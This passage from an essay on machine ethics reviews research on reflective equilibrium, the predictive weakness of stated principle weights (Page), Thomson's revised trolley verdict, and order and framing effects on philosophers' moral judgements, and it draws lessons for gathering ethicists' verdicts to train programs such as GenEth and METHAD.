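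The bioethicist John Arras raised a similar doubt about reflective equilibrium in *The Way We Reason Now* (2007). He observed that bioethicists from rival schools had come to describe their method as reflective equilibrium. He argued that the wide version is too demanding for anyone who has to make a decision, because there is no obvious limit to the moral, social and scientific theories she would have to consider. It also provides no guidance on which to revise when they conflict. He also doubted that coherence is enough to justify a view.

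His article is a philosophical argument, not a study of ethicists at work, but its practical point is hard to dispute. A consultant at a patient's bedside has no time to test her view against every rival theory. At best, her verdict comes from a narrow equilibrium among the principles and cases she already knows, so a program trained on such verdicts does not learn the results of wide reflective equilibrium.

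### Whether people's rankings predict their decisions

If people decide cases by weighing principles, someone who cares unusually strongly about autonomy should judge some cases differently from someone who doesn't. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tested this in an experiment with 94 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland, whose average age was 21.5, so the results are not direct evidence about ethicists.

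Page used the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress and added confidentiality and truth-telling. The students compared the six principles in pairs, which makes 15 comparisons, and rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how much more important one was than the other. A standard method, the analytic hierarchy process, converts such comparisons into weights that add up to 1. On average, non-maleficence had a weight of 0.25, and the others ranged from 0.12 for truth-telling to 0.16. Individuals differed a lot. One student's weights were 0.48 for non-maleficence and 0.02 for confidentiality, while another's were 0.07 and 0.47.

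The students also rated how ethical an action was in each of four medical dilemmas, and whether they would do the same. The dilemmas concerned fertility treatment, a doctor's confidentiality, a patient's wish to die, and a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses. None of the 24 correlations between a principle's weight and the rating of an action was statistically significant. The largest was −0.17, which would account for about 3% of the variation in ratings. The weight students gave to confidentiality had a correlation of only 0.07 with their judgements in the confidentiality case.

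Page's results don't quite establish her conclusion that people say they value the principles but don't use them directly in making decisions. With 94 participants, a true correlation of 0.2 would have only about an even chance of reaching significance. The weights were also unreliable. Someone who rates autonomy as twice as important as justice, and justice as three times as important as beneficence, should rate autonomy as six times as important as beneficence. The usual limit for this kind of inconsistency is 0.10, and the students averaged 0.32.

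Page's preferred explanation is that nobody has a good model of how people use the principles when they decide. She also suggests that the details of a case may change how much each principle matters, as Ross would have expected. She cites a study by Landau and Osmo of Israeli social workers, who did have professional experience. They too changed the importance they gave to principles from case to case.

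The safer conclusion for a designer is that the weights people say they give to moral principles are poor data. A program that applied ethicists' stated general weight for autonomy to every case might not reproduce their decisions. METHAD avoids this problem by learning its weights from verdicts. Repeating Page's experiment on clinical ethicists would show whether training makes people's general rankings a better predictor of their decisions.

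### Thomson's change of mind about the trolley

Moral philosophers have more time than hospital consultants, and they often publish their reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that philosophers are probably using reflective equilibrium whenever they support principles with arguments and examples. This criterion is very broad, since most articles in moral philosophy would meet it.

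Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, applies a stricter version of reflective equilibrium. She reconstructs a 2008 article by Judith Jarvis Thomson as a series of explicit adjustments, though she does not claim that Thomson had the method in mind. The article is a good subject because in it Thomson gives up a judgement she had defended in 1985, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five workmen towards one.

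In the reconstruction, Thomson starts with this judgement and three others about cases. A judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages, a trolley's driver must steer towards one workman instead of five, and a bystander must not push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley. She also holds that duties not to interfere with people are weightier than duties to help them. Two principles account for the other three cases:

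- You must let five people die if saving them requires killing one.
- You must not kill five people if you can kill one instead.

The bystander case conflicts with the first principle. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die, but if he diverts the trolley, he kills one.

Thomson could restore consistency by giving up her judgement about the bystander. Rechnitzer argues that this would be too quick, because the judgement is credible in its own right and two principles that fit three cases are not enough to outweigh it. In the formal model of Beisbart and colleagues, by contrast, an agent who had adopted these two principles would drop the judgement immediately under the usual weights, because contradicting the theory would count against the agent more than giving up one initial commitment.

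Thomson instead considers more cases. In one, the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. She thinks that he must not then kill the workman to avoid dying for his own good deed, although he has no duty to sacrifice himself and may let the five die. In the next case, he can't turn the trolley onto himself. If he would not have done so anyway, he still has no right to make someone else die for his good deed. If he would have, he still can't demand the same sacrifice of the workman, who has no duty to make it. So neither a selfish nor a generous bystander may divert the trolley onto the workman, and it would be odd if a bystander we know nothing about could. Rechnitzer thinks that these steps allow Thomson to defend giving up her original judgement.

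In a step of her own, Rechnitzer replaces most of the nine accumulated principles with the general claim that duties not to interfere outweigh duties to help, which leaves three principles. She still denies that the result is a reflective equilibrium. Thomson does not support her position with background theories or compare it with rival positions, and she relies on disputed distinctions such as the one between killing and letting die. Others also reject some of Thomson's judgements. Frances Kamm objects that we may sometimes draft people as soldiers even if we would not volunteer ourselves.

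Thomson's argument depended mostly on the new cases. The formal model has a fixed pool of sentences, so it could not have produced the case of a bystander with a third option, and an ethicist using GenEth would have to think of that case herself.

The reconstruction also raises a question about what to collect from ethicists. A program trained on Thomson's 1985 verdict would contradict her 2008 verdict on the same case. Rechnitzer points out that someone could accept the new conclusion and still have a strong intuition that the bystander may divert the trolley. If researchers asked Thomson for her first reaction, they would record a view she no longer holds.

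### Order effects among professional philosophers

Many experiments have found that irrelevant details affect ordinary people's moral judgements. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* discusses a common response, the expertise defence, on which trained philosophers are less vulnerable to this effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested this by changing the order in which people read pairs of cases. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

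Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then looked for conditions under which the effect would disappear. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Every participant read about diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, and about either pushing someone in front of it or dropping him onto the track through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

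Pushing scored about the same in either position, 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. Diverting the boxcar scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the average moved from slightly good to slightly bad. As a result, people who read about diverting the boxcar second were more likely to give both acts the same rating:

| Group | Same rating, diverting first | Same rating, diverting second |
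|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read about pushing | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who read about the trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

Ethics specialists seem to have been more sensitive to order than other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 of them and the difference was not statistically significant. Order effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had stable opinions. Half of the participants were told to consider other versions of the case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but order affected their answers just as much.

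Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none. Although the expected numbers were identical, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when they described how many would be saved.

One reply is that these responses may be rational. David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same wording should then have the same effect in the second scenario a person sees. Instead, answers to the second scenario moved towards those that people gave under the opposite wording. They add that experts would probably know the numbers were meant to be exact.

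Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood have defended some order effects by arguing that people can learn something from the first case that bears on the second. Someone who has just considered pushing a man to his death may notice that diverting the boxcar also kills someone. This explanation is plausible for newcomers, but less so for specialists in ethics, who have known both cases for years.

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that philosophers in that study were about as biased as other people, but in the opposite direction. Philosophical training may therefore change a bias without removing it.

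The evidence on principles is mixed. The doctrine of double effect says that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers supported the doctrine after seeing the earlier cases in one order, and 46% after seeing them in the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the order effect did not recur. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also remain reluctant to believe that order would sway the very best experts, and mention Thomson as an example.

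These experiments do not show that order affects philosophers' published conclusions, because rating a case after a minute or two is very different from writing an article about it. But providing verdicts for a training set is much more like the experiments. An ethicist working with GenEth enters her cases one after another, and the contradictions the program reports help determine which case she considers next.

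The order of the cases could even reverse a majority. Most of the ethics specialists distinguished between diverting the trolley and pushing the man when diverting came first, but a small majority rated the two acts equally when it came second. With about 50 people in each group, that second majority might not hold in a larger sample, but designers who asked everyone in the same order would miss the effect. They could vary the order between ethicists and train the program only on verdicts that stay the same. This would probably keep the verdict against pushing the man and exclude the one about diverting the trolley, on which Thomson changed her mind.
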